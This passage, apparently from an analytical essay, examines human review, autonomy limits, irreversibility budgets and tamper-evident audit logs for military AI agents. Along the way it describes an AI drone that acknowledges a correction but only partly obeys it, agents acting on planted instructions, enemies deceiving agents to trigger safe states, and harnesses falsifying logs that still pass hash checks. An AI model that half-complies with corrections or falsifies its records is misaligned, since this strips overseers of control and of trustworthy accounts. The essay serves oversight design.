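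The cadets did no better than the public at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues count cadets as rejecting correct recommendations in 44.4 per cent of rounds, and the public in 45.1 per cent. The cadets' figure probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to include cadets who had already identified the aircraft correctly and had nothing to change. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is close to the number of easy rounds in which they would have received any AI advice at all.

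The Israeli evidence comes from software much closer to real targeting. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of a targeting system. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage, but explanations of the recommendations reduced this aversion. A Carnegie Endowment article (2026), apparently about the same research, also reports no automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

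An officer can be wary of a machine without being able to spot its mistakes. If he distrusts every recommendation, he will reject good and bad ones alike. An explanation that makes him more willing to approve a target helps only if the target is right. Participants in an experiment also know they are being studied, and they have no commander waiting for their next fifty approvals.

Advice can also change what people consider acceptable. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with either a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians'. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians, 48 per cent moved towards that option. The effect was large (r = 0.58) and almost the same for robot and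 human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had moved changed their answers again. No group answered twice without advice, so a few might have changed their minds anyway, but a commander should still worry if staff change their moral judgements to match the latest recommendation.

Findings from police research are mixed. ALGOPOL's *New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers' judgment* (2023) reports that officers trusted a predictive system only when it confirmed what they already thought, even if it came with an explanation. A system used this way makes people more certain but not more accurate.

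In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 members of the public to compare a photograph of a robber with three similar-looking men whom facial recognition software had supposedly found. They randomly assigned the men confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the men's likeness to the robber on a seven-point scale, giving averages of 4.21 for the man scored 98, 3.58 for the man scored 90 and 3.20 for the man scored 84, a moderate effect (partial eta squared 0.10). But the scores did not affect whom participants picked, and each man received about a third of the identifications. More worryingly, 110 participants picked someone, although all three men were presumably innocent. Only 21 participants did well on the attention check, so the detailed results should be treated with caution.

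There are still few experiments on working investigators. The College of Policing, which sets standards for police in England and Wales, lists a study now recruiting people with law enforcement or intelligence experience. The study seeks at least 120 responses, or about 24 for each version of the experiment. With groups that small, it can reliably detect only large effects.

A study of radiologists suggests why the military results may be too reassuring. As *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

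The radiologists had seen the software succeed ten times in a row, whereas the advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong about as often as it was right, so no one came to trust it. An officer whose agent has been right about the past two hundred targets is in a position more like the radiologists'.

### Making review more reliable

Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Participants in the aircraft experiments did this, which may be one reason so few cadets deferred to wrong advice. The radiologists saw the suggestion along with the image, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the order mattered. A similar precaution would suit police work. Stewart and Kukucka describe a study in which researchers shuffled the results of a fingerprint search, and examiners more often declared a match with whichever print came first. Some examiners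 therefore want the software to hide the scores and shuffle the candidates.

Asking a reviewer to make a judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation works only if the reviewer has independent evidence. An officer who forms an opinion from the agent's summary alone has no independent basis for that opinion. The officer also needs the images and records behind the summary, and enough time to examine them. Even then, the officer can't assess buildings that the agent left off the list.

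A targeting unit could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by mixing files with known faults into their queue. Airport security software already does something similar, adding pictures of fake weapons to X-ray scans of real bags to test whether screeners notice them. If reviewers caught 50 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably lie between 40 and 60 per cent. If they caught five of ten, the range would be about 19 to 81 per cent, so a unit would learn little from a handful of tests. At ten minutes each, 100 planted files would take about 17 reviewer-hours. The software must make it impossible for a planted target to reach a unit that could attack it, and units should not run these tests during urgent operations.

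Testing officers with planted errors is probably the most useful way to improve accountability, because it would replace the invented detection rate in the calculation above with a measured one. An inspector could then ask why a unit kept the same review procedure after its officers had missed half of the planted errors.

Workload caps address fatigue. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes an experiment on spotting undersea threats. Automatic cues did not improve detection when participants were alert. Fatigue made participants more confident in their false alarms, which is dangerous when a weapon is involved. A cap of six files an hour would let seven reviewers clear 1,008 targets a day. A commander who wanted more would have to find more reviewers or lift the cap, and someone could later ask him why he lifted it. But a cap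 cannot make anyone concentrate. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* points out that systems that lighten mental work can also encourage people to hand over their judgement.

A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. In the earlier calculation, an independent second reviewer who also caught half of the errors would reduce the 50 wrong targets to 25. But two people reading the same summary will tend to miss the same omission. If the second caught only a fifth of what the first had missed, 40 wrong targets would remain, and reviewing would take twice the work. It would be better to give the second reviewer different evidence, such as a new image or another agency's records, and to do this only for strikes that could kill many civilians.

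The Cove suggests flagging recommendations when the model is new, an ally supplied it, or nobody can verify its training data. The flag would require more documentation and might trigger a later review, but it would not stop a strike. In the West Point results, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively. This offers some support for the idea, since the cadets seem to use information about reliability when they get it.

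### When slower review costs lives

Delay can kill people too, because a rocket crew that escapes while an officer studies its file may fire on a town an hour later. Human judgement is also fallible. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

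Whether review is worth the delay depends on numbers that commanders rarely have to state. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed target is wrong, *d* the chance that review catches the mistake, *h* the number of civilians a wrong strike would kill, and *c* the average number of deaths that the delay causes. Ignoring good targets that reviewers reject by mistake, review saves lives if

$$p \times d \times h > c$$

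With the earlier illustrative rates and four civilian deaths from each wrong strike, the left side is 0.10 × 0.50 × 4 = 0.2. Review then saves lives unless the delay leads to more than one death for every five targets. That might happen when the targets are rocket crews, but almost certainly not when they are warehouses, which don't move.

Adding reviewers also needn't lengthen the delay. If seven people work in parallel and no queue builds up, review delays each strike by ten minutes, however many targets there are in a day. Cutting the review to twenty seconds would save less than ten minutes per strike, which matters for a moving launcher but for few other targets. The *Vincennes* crew was already deciding in a hurry, so that case is weak evidence for giving people less time, though it does support giving them clearer information and training them to use it.

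Supporters of AI targeting argue that greater precision will spare civilians overall. In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) reply that no evidence shows such a reduction and that the available evidence suggests the opposite. They blame the volume of targets, the speed of the process and the incentives around it. Their evidence comes largely from Gaza, where the army had reportedly also raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept, so the software's effect can't be isolated. Still, those who claim the benefit ought to demonstrate it. A lower error rate may not be enough if the number of strikes rises, because 200 strikes with a 15 per cent error rate produce 30 mistakes, while 1,000 strikes with a 10 per cent error rate produce 100.

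The case for not requiring a person to approve each shot is strongest for a ship's defences against incoming missiles, because no reviewer could respond in time. People can still decide beforehand where, when and against what those defences may fire.

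## Limits on what an agent may do without asking

Commanders could limit AI agents in advance, much as navies do with the guns that defend their ships against missiles. A commander would set where an agent may work, for how long and on what, instead of reviewing every action. The agent would have to ask before going beyond those limits.

### Limits on defensive weapons

The Phalanx gun finds incoming missiles by radar and fires at them without a person's permission. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) describes such guns as a warship's last defence, built to respond faster than people can.

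Phalanx is otherwise tightly restricted. SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), written with the ICRC, found that people could restrict where, when and for how long every existing autonomous weapon operated, and what it could attack. Armed forces also control the surroundings, for instance by warning civilian ships and aircraft to stay away, and have someone monitor the weapon who can intervene.

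No single limit is enough. Restricting a weapon to one type of target works for incoming missiles, which are always military, but not for trucks, which civilians also drive. Time limits matter because a house stops being a lawful target when the soldiers leave it. Landmines have no time limit. Armies fenced off minefields and put up warning signs, but SIPRI judges that these measures failed to protect civilians, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines.

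Where a weapon is used matters as much as the weapon itself. Defense One (2025) points out that a Phalanx firing in open water is unlikely to harm bystanders. The US military also has a land version that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, and people may live under its line of fire.

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Watts think air defence sets a bad precedent. After cataloguing 28 systems, they argue that automation has left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles", even where armed forces controlled the weapon's settings and surroundings. SIPRI recounts that after the Patriot accidents of 2003, the batteries' commander asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". John Hawley, who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in CNAS's *Patriot Wars* that he has become less optimistic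 about near-autonomous systems.

They are right about supervision, but three of the four cases Bode and Watts examine in detail involved airliners flying within range of an active air-defence system, so nobody had kept civilians out of the area. These cases support making limits stricter more than they support abandoning limits. SIPRI similarly concludes that where people are too slow to supervise a weapon, tighter controls on it and its surroundings have to compensate.

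### Equivalent limits for software

An agent that searches databases has no fuel or range to hold it back, so someone has to invent equivalents. A hypothetical agent looking for smugglers' trucks might have these limits:

- area: cameras in two border districts
- time: six hours, after which an officer must renew its authority
- target type: one model of truck, and no searches for named people
- data access: traffic cameras and vehicle registrations, but no phone records
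- number of actions: 200 searches, and two drones at a time

The databases and drone controls should enforce these limits by rejecting any request that exceeds them. Writing the limits into the agent's instructions is much weaker, because the agent may misread them or come across planted text that overrides them. If the officer doesn't answer a renewal request, the authority should lapse, so that a six-hour authorization can't continue for six weeks without the officer's approval.

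### Asking before what can't be undone

Another approach is to let agents take actions they can reverse and make them ask before taking others. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes:

- R0: the agent only reads.
- R1: it can restore the previous state exactly, without anyone's help and before any outsider has seen or acted on the change.
- R2: undoing the action leaves a small difference that the person responsible accepts.
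- R3: by default, this covers destructive changes inside a closed system.
- R4: this covers disclosures to outsiders and any action the software doesn't recognise.

The software asks for approval for any action at level R2 or higher. An agent that sends a suspect's name to a foreign police force has taken an R4 action even if it can delete the message, because someone may already have read it.

*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) would let an agent act without asking if, even in the worst case, it could undo the result within a set budget. Recalling a drone uses little fuel, for example, but the convoy it was protecting may have driven into an ambush while it was away, and the recall would not undo that harm.

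People disagree about the classes. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 software tools with AI assistance, and Sufi then rated 148 of them again, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher, so the draft may have been too permissive.

They also replayed recordings of 2,158 agent runs to see when their software would have asked for approval. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A version that became stricter about sending data once an agent had read any would have asked before all 29 actions. A simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing would have asked before 18. The stricter version did better only because it treated web visits as possible leaks. Each approach would have made about 1.6 requests per harmless run, so an organisation with 10,000 such runs a day would face about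 16,000 requests daily.

Reversibility is a poor test for surveillance. Searching a database changes nothing in it, so it counts as R0 and the software would never ask for approval, even though the search intrudes on privacy. Waghmare and Sufi accept that reversibility can't replace a judgement of severity. An agent with access to personal records therefore needs a separate limit on whose records it may open.

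### Sahoo's six failures and control score

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a framework for military agents. The framework lists six ways people can lose control and gives each a measure from 0 to 1, where 1 means full control.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the person who gave it | 1 minus the average "semantic distance" between intended and actual meanings |
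| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but barely changes its behaviour | Actual change divided by intended change, relative to a target |
| Belief resistance | The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's judgement | 1 minus the largest gap between their confidence levels, relative to a maximum |
| Commitment irreversibility | Small, authorised actions add up to something nobody can undo | Share of the irreversibility budget remaining |
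| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent goes out of date | 1 minus the time since the last confirmed update, relative to a maximum |
| Cascade severance | One faulty agent makes others defensive until the group stops responding | Share of agents that respond and follow orders |

The irreversibility budget works like a spending limit. Each action $a_j$ has a score $\iota(a_j)$ between 0, for a database query, and 1, for transmitting permission to release a weapon. The agent keeps a running total:

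$$I_C(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \iota(a_j)$$

The commander sets a budget, $I_B$. When the total reaches this budget, the agent must pause until a person authorises it again. The agent must also show its planned actions and how much of the budget they would use. A group of agents also has a collective budget.

Sahoo's Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six measures:

$$\text{CQS} = \min(n_1, n_2, n_3, n_4, n_5, n_6)$$

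The score determines how much the agent may do:

| Score | Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | Continue the mission |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | Continue, with more frequent updates and active review |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted | Take reversible actions only, with its budget frozen |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal | Hold position and protect itself; anything else needs approval |
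| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Carry out a preset routine, such as returning to base or powering down |

Software outside the agent imposes the restrictions, so that the agent can't plan its way around them. Sahoo also divides the work among developers, procurement agencies, commanders, national regulators and international bodies. A score below 0.6 triggers a review that must decide which of these parties was at fault.

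### Eight drones at a river crossing

Sahoo illustrates the framework with eight surveillance drones watching a contested river crossing. Each has an irreversibility budget of 5.0, the group has 25.0, and the commander confirms their status every 15 minutes. DoD Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover unarmed platforms, so if these drones carry no weapons, a scheme like Sahoo's might be the main control on them.

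At minute 23 an enemy feeds the eight drones false sensor data suggesting a valuable target, and three accept it. At minute 28 the commander orders all eight to ignore the target. Two of the three comply, but the third acknowledges the order and then moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere. The score falls to 0.58, which triggers restrictions on the whole group.

At minute 33 the commander resets the third drone's beliefs about the target, and the drone then rebuilds them from verified sources. By minute 45 the group is back to normal.

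| Minute | Interpretation | Correction | Belief | Budget left | Updates | Group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 45 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | 0.86 |

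Nobody flew this mission. Sahoo reports no experiment, and the invented numbers don't always follow the framework's own formulas.

### Problems with the score

The score at minute 28 was 0.58 because it is the minimum of six measures, and the belief measure was the lowest. It would have been 0.58 even if the drone had obeyed the correction perfectly, so Sahoo is wrong to claim that it reflected the combined effect of the falling correction and belief measures. Multiplying the two measures would give 0.39, which reflects both declines, but Sahoo would then need new thresholds. The commander's screen does show all six measures, which are more informative than the score.

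The correction measure also changes scale. At minutes 0 and 33, Sahoo divides by a target of 1.0, so ratios of 0.92 and 0.88 stay the same. At minute 28 the target is 0.6, which turns a ratio of 0.40 into 0.67. With a target of 1.0, the score would have been 0.40, on the edge of the minimal level. The correction alert goes off below 0.6, so at 0.67 a drone that had disregarded most of a direct order wouldn't have triggered it. The group measure stays at 1.00, although by Sahoo's definition one disobedient drone in eight should lower it to 0.875.

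The final score of 0.86 is impossible unless someone raised the budget. At minute 33 the budget measure was 0.71, meaning that 29 per cent, or 1.45 out of 5.0, was gone. Since the total used can only grow, the measure can't recover by itself, and the score can't be higher than any of its six parts. To reach 0.86, the commander would have needed to raise the budget to at least

$$1.45 / 0.14 \approx 10.4$$

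which is more than double. Sahoo allows commanders to replenish budgets, but the example never mentions it. Without that, the drones would have remained at the elevated level for the rest of the mission. If the commander did double the budget, part of the "recovery" was just a more generous limit.

Including the budget in the minimum also makes most of the budget unusable. Once a drone has used just over 40 per cent of its budget, its score drops below 0.6, which freezes the rest. The low-budget alert, set at 30 per cent remaining, would rarely go off. If all eight drones stopped at about 2.0 each, they would use 16 in total and never reach the collective limit of 25. Sahoo could fix this by removing the budget from the score and keeping it as a separate limit.

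It is less clear how to measure "semantic distance" in the field. Before deployment, a panel can write down what each test order means and compare that with what the agent does. During a mission, nobody has written down exactly what "keep an eye on the crossing" means, yet in Sahoo's example the interpretation measure falls from 0.95 to 0.91. The commander could spell out every order, which takes time, or a second AI model could estimate the distance, but someone would have to check that model. An average can also hide serious errors, since a measure of 0.95 over 100 orders could mean that the agent completely misunderstood five of them, including an order not to fire. Sahoo acknowledges that the distance function still needs designing and that all six measures need calibration.

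The belief measure treats any disagreement as a loss of control, even when the agent is right. Suppose an operator is 90 per cent sure that a building is a barracks, but the agent has seen ambulances outside and puts the chance at 20 per cent. If the maximum gap is 1, as in Sahoo's example, the measure falls to 0.3 and the agent loses most of its permissions. A belief reset could then erase the agent's warning. Sahoo requires the agent to present its evidence when it disagrees, and the operator should have to look at that evidence before ordering a reset.

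The framework would also be demanding for its commander. SIPRI cites a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke of one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. Eight drones with one sensor each would need 17 people.

Sahoo's five levels don't depend on the score. Simpler events could trigger them, such as a missed update, a disobeyed order or an exhausted budget. An inspector could check whether those events had happened without deciding what a score of 0.58 means.

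### One budget for many agents

Limits on each agent can fail when many agents act at once. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, for a company that could tolerate $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. When a price alert gave every agent a reason to buy, they all stayed within their own limits, but the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times what it could tolerate. With 1,000 agents, it reached 48 times. A shared budget that blocked purchases before they were made kept exposure at about half of what the company could tolerate.

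Military agents could fail in the same way if a false radar signal reached all of them. Mohammadi also examined recordings of agents that had encountered the same planted instruction, and found that on average 84 per cent of them took the same outside action. Sahoo's collective budget would at least count all the agents' actions together, but Mohammadi argues that adding up scores is too crude for large groups of agents whose mistakes are linked.

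Even a shared budget depends on accurate scores. When Mohammadi set the scores at half their true level, exposure exceeded the tolerance in 32 per cent of runs. When the event that set off the buying also made losses harder to recover, the figure was 59 per cent. Military scores are harder to check because tasking a drone has no dollar price. Lowering the score for tasking a drone from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the number of drones an agent can task on the same budget, so the commander who sets the budget shouldn't also set the scores.

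### When contact is lost

An agent that loses contact can't ask for permission, so it needs a default action. SIPRI lists three for weapons: stop, self-destruct or return to a set area. Sahoo would have an agent take only cautious, reversible actions from a missed update until contact resumes.

None of these is safe in every situation. A drone that lands may fall into enemy hands, and one that self-destructs over a town may kill someone. Stopping is usually harmless for a database agent, but it can leave a convoy without a drone if the agent has just reassigned the old one and hasn't yet assigned a replacement. Developers should therefore choose and test a safe state for each stage of a mission, and the commander should know what it is before launch.

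An enemy may also trigger the safe state deliberately, by jamming or deceiving the agents until their own safeguards take them out of action. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance." In the river example, misleading three drones was enough to restrict eight. Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random within approved ranges. This would make them harder to exploit, but an investigator couldn't tell whether a drone should have stopped unless the log recorded the threshold in force.

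SIPRI recommends tighter limits on targets and a fail-safe for missions where jamming is likely, even though letting agents carry on without contact would keep the enemy from gaining anything by jamming them. An armed drone that lost contact might then be allowed to keep shooting at incoming missiles, but not at trucks.

### Speed and pressure to loosen the limits

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose a more flexible arrangement. They describe five levels of autonomy and match each with a form of human involvement. The levels range from software that gathers data, finds patterns and makes recommendations to systems that direct themselves in complex surroundings. People would have to approve actions at "defined escalation thresholds", and commanders would adjust an agent's autonomy to the mission and its risks.

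Annett and Giordano's levels describe how much work a system does, whereas Sahoo's change during a mission as control gets better or worse. Annett and Giordano don't define their thresholds or report a test, which avoids arithmetic errors like Sahoo's but leaves an inspector with nothing to measure. They want more human involvement when risks are high and more autonomy when time is short. These rules conflict when a rocket launcher is in a residential street, because the risk is high and time is short. They also cite Directive 3000.09 as requiring human involvement in every engagement, which it doesn't.

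ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) would make semi-autonomous operation the default and full autonomy a "mission-tailored exception". Such a limit doesn't slow an agent until the agent reaches it. For example, an exclusion zone around a ship doesn't slow the ship's guns. This is a response to the possible objection that an enemy whose agents never stop to ask will act first.

A fixed budget can block needed actions when many requests arrive at once. In Mohammadi's simulation, a budget equal to the company's tolerance allowed all routine purchases before the price alert but only 14 per cent of those during the rush. Ordinary business then stalled until the budget renewed. In a battle, the rush may matter most. Allowing an authority to approve up to 50 further actions per period restored activity after the rush to 93 per cent and added $75,000 of exposure. Commanders could similarly decide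 before an operation who may extend a limit, by how much, and who takes over if that person is unreachable.

Pressure to loosen the limits is the more serious problem, because the commander who wants more strikes may also control the budget. Küsters and Conradie argue that incentives and political pressure have undermined human oversight in recent wars, even where a person was formally in the loop. The Israeli army's reported decision to accept more civilian deaths in Gaza suggests how far limits can be loosened during a war. In Mohammadi's simulation, doubling the budget caused the company to exceed its tolerance in up to 33 per cent of runs.

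Commanders still need some way to change a limit, since the people who set it may have misjudged the battle. Mohammadi's design leaves the original budget alone and records any extra as a separate exception approved by an authority. A military version could require the next commander up to approve each exception, and could make it expire after 12 hours. Headquarters could keep renewing the exception, but an officer would have to sign each renewal.

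## Audit trails

An audit trail is a record that lets a reviewer reconstruct who or what did something, when, on what authority and with what information. An officer's signature on a renewed limit, for example, is useful only if someone can later find it and see what it allowed. Records of what AI agents do are easy to produce, because software can log every step as it runs, but giving an investigator good reason to believe those records is harder.

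### What a record has to hold

Rousek (2026), in *Engineering Governable Agentic Workflows with Large Language Models for Defence Decision Support*, argues that software must record its steps during a task because nobody can reliably reconstruct them later. He proposes, but has not tested, a workflow for intelligence analysis that saves a named document at each of six stages, from the original request to the decision to release the result.

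The table shows two hypothetical entries, one from the strike on the clinic and one from the agent that looks for smugglers' trucks. Bills before the US Congress on target-selection records might cover the strike.

| Field | Target recommendation | Database search |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model | Target-file agent 14, model version 3.2 | Vehicle-search agent 6, model version 5.0 |
| Authorising person | Brigade commander, order 212 | Duty inspector; authority ends at 18:00 |
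| Instructions | Prepare files on the militia's communications sites | Find box trucks of one model that crossed the district line between 02:00 and 04:00 |
| Data consulted, with dates | Site database, entry last checked 26 months ago; drone image, 6 days old | Traffic cameras, last night; vehicle register, updated yesterday |
| Tool calls | Two database queries and one image request, with exact parameters | Three camera searches and 14 register look-ups, with exact parameters |
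| Output | One-page file marked "high confidence", with no date for the database entry | List of 14 trucks |
| Human edits | None | Inspector removed 11 trucks that make regular deliveries |
| Approval | Operator opened the file at 14:06 and approved it at 14:10 | Inspector approved three stops at 09:20 |
| Result | Strike at 14:31; the building was a clinic | Officers stopped two trucks and found nothing; they never located the third |

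An investigator who compared the data with the output in the first entry would see that the agent had retrieved the date of the last check but left it out. The times show that the operator had four minutes. If the log held only the output and the approval, the operator would seem either to have approved a sound file and been unlucky, or to have been careless.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) would also record the action an agent proposed separately from the one that ran, along with the automatic checks in between. Without these records, the log might show only a harmless final action when a safeguard blocks or alters a request.

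An approval also has to identify what it covers. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the internet standards body IETF, specifies that a separate server should issue the permission and that clicking "confirm" in an agent's own window is not enough. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the draft's minimum log fields include the action requested but not its details, such as who would receive an email. For a strike, the permission should name the coordinates and the version of the target file. Otherwise an agent could use the approval for one building to attack another.

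### Hash chains

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long in the widely used SHA-256 version. Changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. Logging software can use this to link its entries:

1. It writes the first entry and computes its hash.
2. It writes the second entry, attaches the first hash, and computes a new hash over both.
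3. It repeats this for every later entry, so that

$$h_i = H(e_i \parallel h_{i-1})$$

where $e_i$ is the entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous hash and $\parallel$ means joining the two.

4. To check the log, a reviewer recomputes the hashes from the start and looks for the first mismatch.

Suppose that after the clinic strike someone changes "26 months" to "2 months" in entry 5,000. The hash of that entry no longer matches the one attached to entry 5,001, so the reviewer discovers that the log was altered.

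But someone who controls the whole log can recompute every hash from entry 5,000 onwards, probably in seconds, and produce a valid chain. They could also delete the last few hundred entries. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on biosecurity software, explains that the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so the shortened log looks like one that ended earlier. An outside party therefore has to hold a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries, because a rewritten chain would end in a different hash and a shortened one would have too few entries.

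An inspector general could keep hourly copies of the latest hash from every log in an army. The copies take up 768 bytes a day for each log and reveal nothing about its contents except how busy the agents were. But someone would have up to an hour to alter a new entry undetected before the next copy, so software that handles strikes should send the inspector general its latest hash after every approval.

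Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their hashes on a public blockchain instead, which costs $2.30 per 100,000 events. They consider this worthwhile when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on someone to trust. That might apply to two allies investigating a joint operation, but not to an army and its inspector.

### Merkle trees

Proving that one entry belongs to a hash chain requires handing over every later entry, or at least its hash, which is unwieldy when there are a million later entries. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, gives a much shorter proof.

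With four entries, the software computes four hashes, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It then hashes *a* and *b* together to get *g*, and *c* and *d* together to get *h*. Finally it hashes *g* and *h* to get the root, which the inspector keeps. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the army gives her that entry along with *d* and *g*. She computes *c* from the entry, *h* from *c* and *d*, and the root from *g* and *h*. If this root matches her copy, the entry was there and nobody has changed it.

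Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. For a million entries, the proof needs

$$\lceil \log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \rceil = 20$$

hashes, or 640 bytes. The inspector can check the file for one strike without seeing the other 999,999 entries, which makes it harder for an army to refuse her on grounds of secrecy.

Public logs of website security certificates already work this way. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the specification for those logs, also describes a proof that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. For a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes. The specification warns that a dishonest log operator can show different versions to different people, so if an inspector and a parliamentary committee both hold roots, they should compare them from time to time.

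None of this requires an army to produce the entry. If the army loses the file, the inspector can use her hash to show that the log once held an entry, but she can't recover its contents from the hash.

### False and missing entries

Hashing makes later changes to a log detectable, but it doesn't show whether the log was true when the software wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on aider, a coding "harness" (the software that runs an agent, calls tools for it and usually writes its log). They added a hash chain to aider and then made it falsify its own records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification all 28 times.

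Harnesses also lose information without anyone tampering. In one set of tests, the unmodified SWE-agent harness saved incomplete records for 19 of 28 runs. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply without recording the calls or the rejection, and nothing in the saved record suggested a gap.

Reading the records more carefully helps little. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records. One AI model flagged 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the originals. The researchers had refined the alterations to make them hard to spot, so cruder forgeries would presumably be easier to catch.

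A second record, written by separate software, worked far better. The researchers logged the messages between the model and the harness, then checked that log and the harness's own against each other. In the strictest test, this caught 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept such a record.

A database server could record a military agent's queries, and a drone's control station could record the orders it receives. These records are much less useful if the commander who runs the agent also controls them. They also can't correct false information in the source. If the agent relied on a 26-month-old database entry that listed a clinic as a militia workshop, the logs would show that it had read the entry, but not that the building was a clinic.

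Independent records matter most for claims that cover every case. Zhao considers a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. A single email without a matching permission disproves this claim, if the permission log is complete. Confirming the claim requires an independent record of every email, because the agent may not have logged them all. An army that claims a person approved every strike would similarly need a separate count of strikes, perhaps from its munitions records, and a matching permission for each one.

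### Accounts and delegated tasks

A log entry is little help if nobody can tell who made it. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) cite estimates that companies have more than 80 machine identities for every human one. Machine identities include automated accounts and access keys as well as agents. Kasselman and colleagues propose giving every agent its own identifier and short-lived credentials that the language model can't read. When an agent requests data, its access token would name both the agent and the person it is acting for. They advise against permanent access keys because anyone who has one can use it.

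Shared accounts cause the same problem. In another of Zhao's examples, a mail server shows four emails from an agent's account, while the agent's signed log contains three. Nobody can tell from the records whether the agent sent the fourth outside its normal route, the log dropped it, or a person used the account. Similarly, if a night shift in an operations room shares one login, an investigator can't tell from the login which person on duty approved a strike.

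Attribution gets harder when agents give each other work. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that records agent B's request to an outside service but not that agent A had asked for it. An investigator would learn which agent acted but not why. Each entry should therefore name the agent that requested the action and the task it came from, as a sample record in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) does. Bindschaedler and colleagues also include the hash of the matching entry in the first agent's log, so that rewriting the instruction afterwards would break the link. An investigator can follow these links back to a person.

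She also needs to know what each agent was allowed to do at the time. Under *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, a delegated agent has only the permissions that everyone above it in the chain also has. Suppose a commander lets a planning agent search two districts and task drones. The planning agent passes some work to an imagery agent, which is normally allowed to search the whole country but never to task drones. For this job, the imagery agent may only search the two districts. If the log listed only its usual permissions, a search of a third district would look legitimate.

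According to *AI Identity* (2026), existing protocols handle a single delegation well, but none can prove cryptographically which person authorised an action three or four delegations down the chain. An army might make up for this with complete logs on its own network, but if a contractor's or ally's agent handles one of the steps, the army would have to trust their logs too. Identifiers can also be stolen, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes, and a thief's actions would then be traced to the wrong agent.

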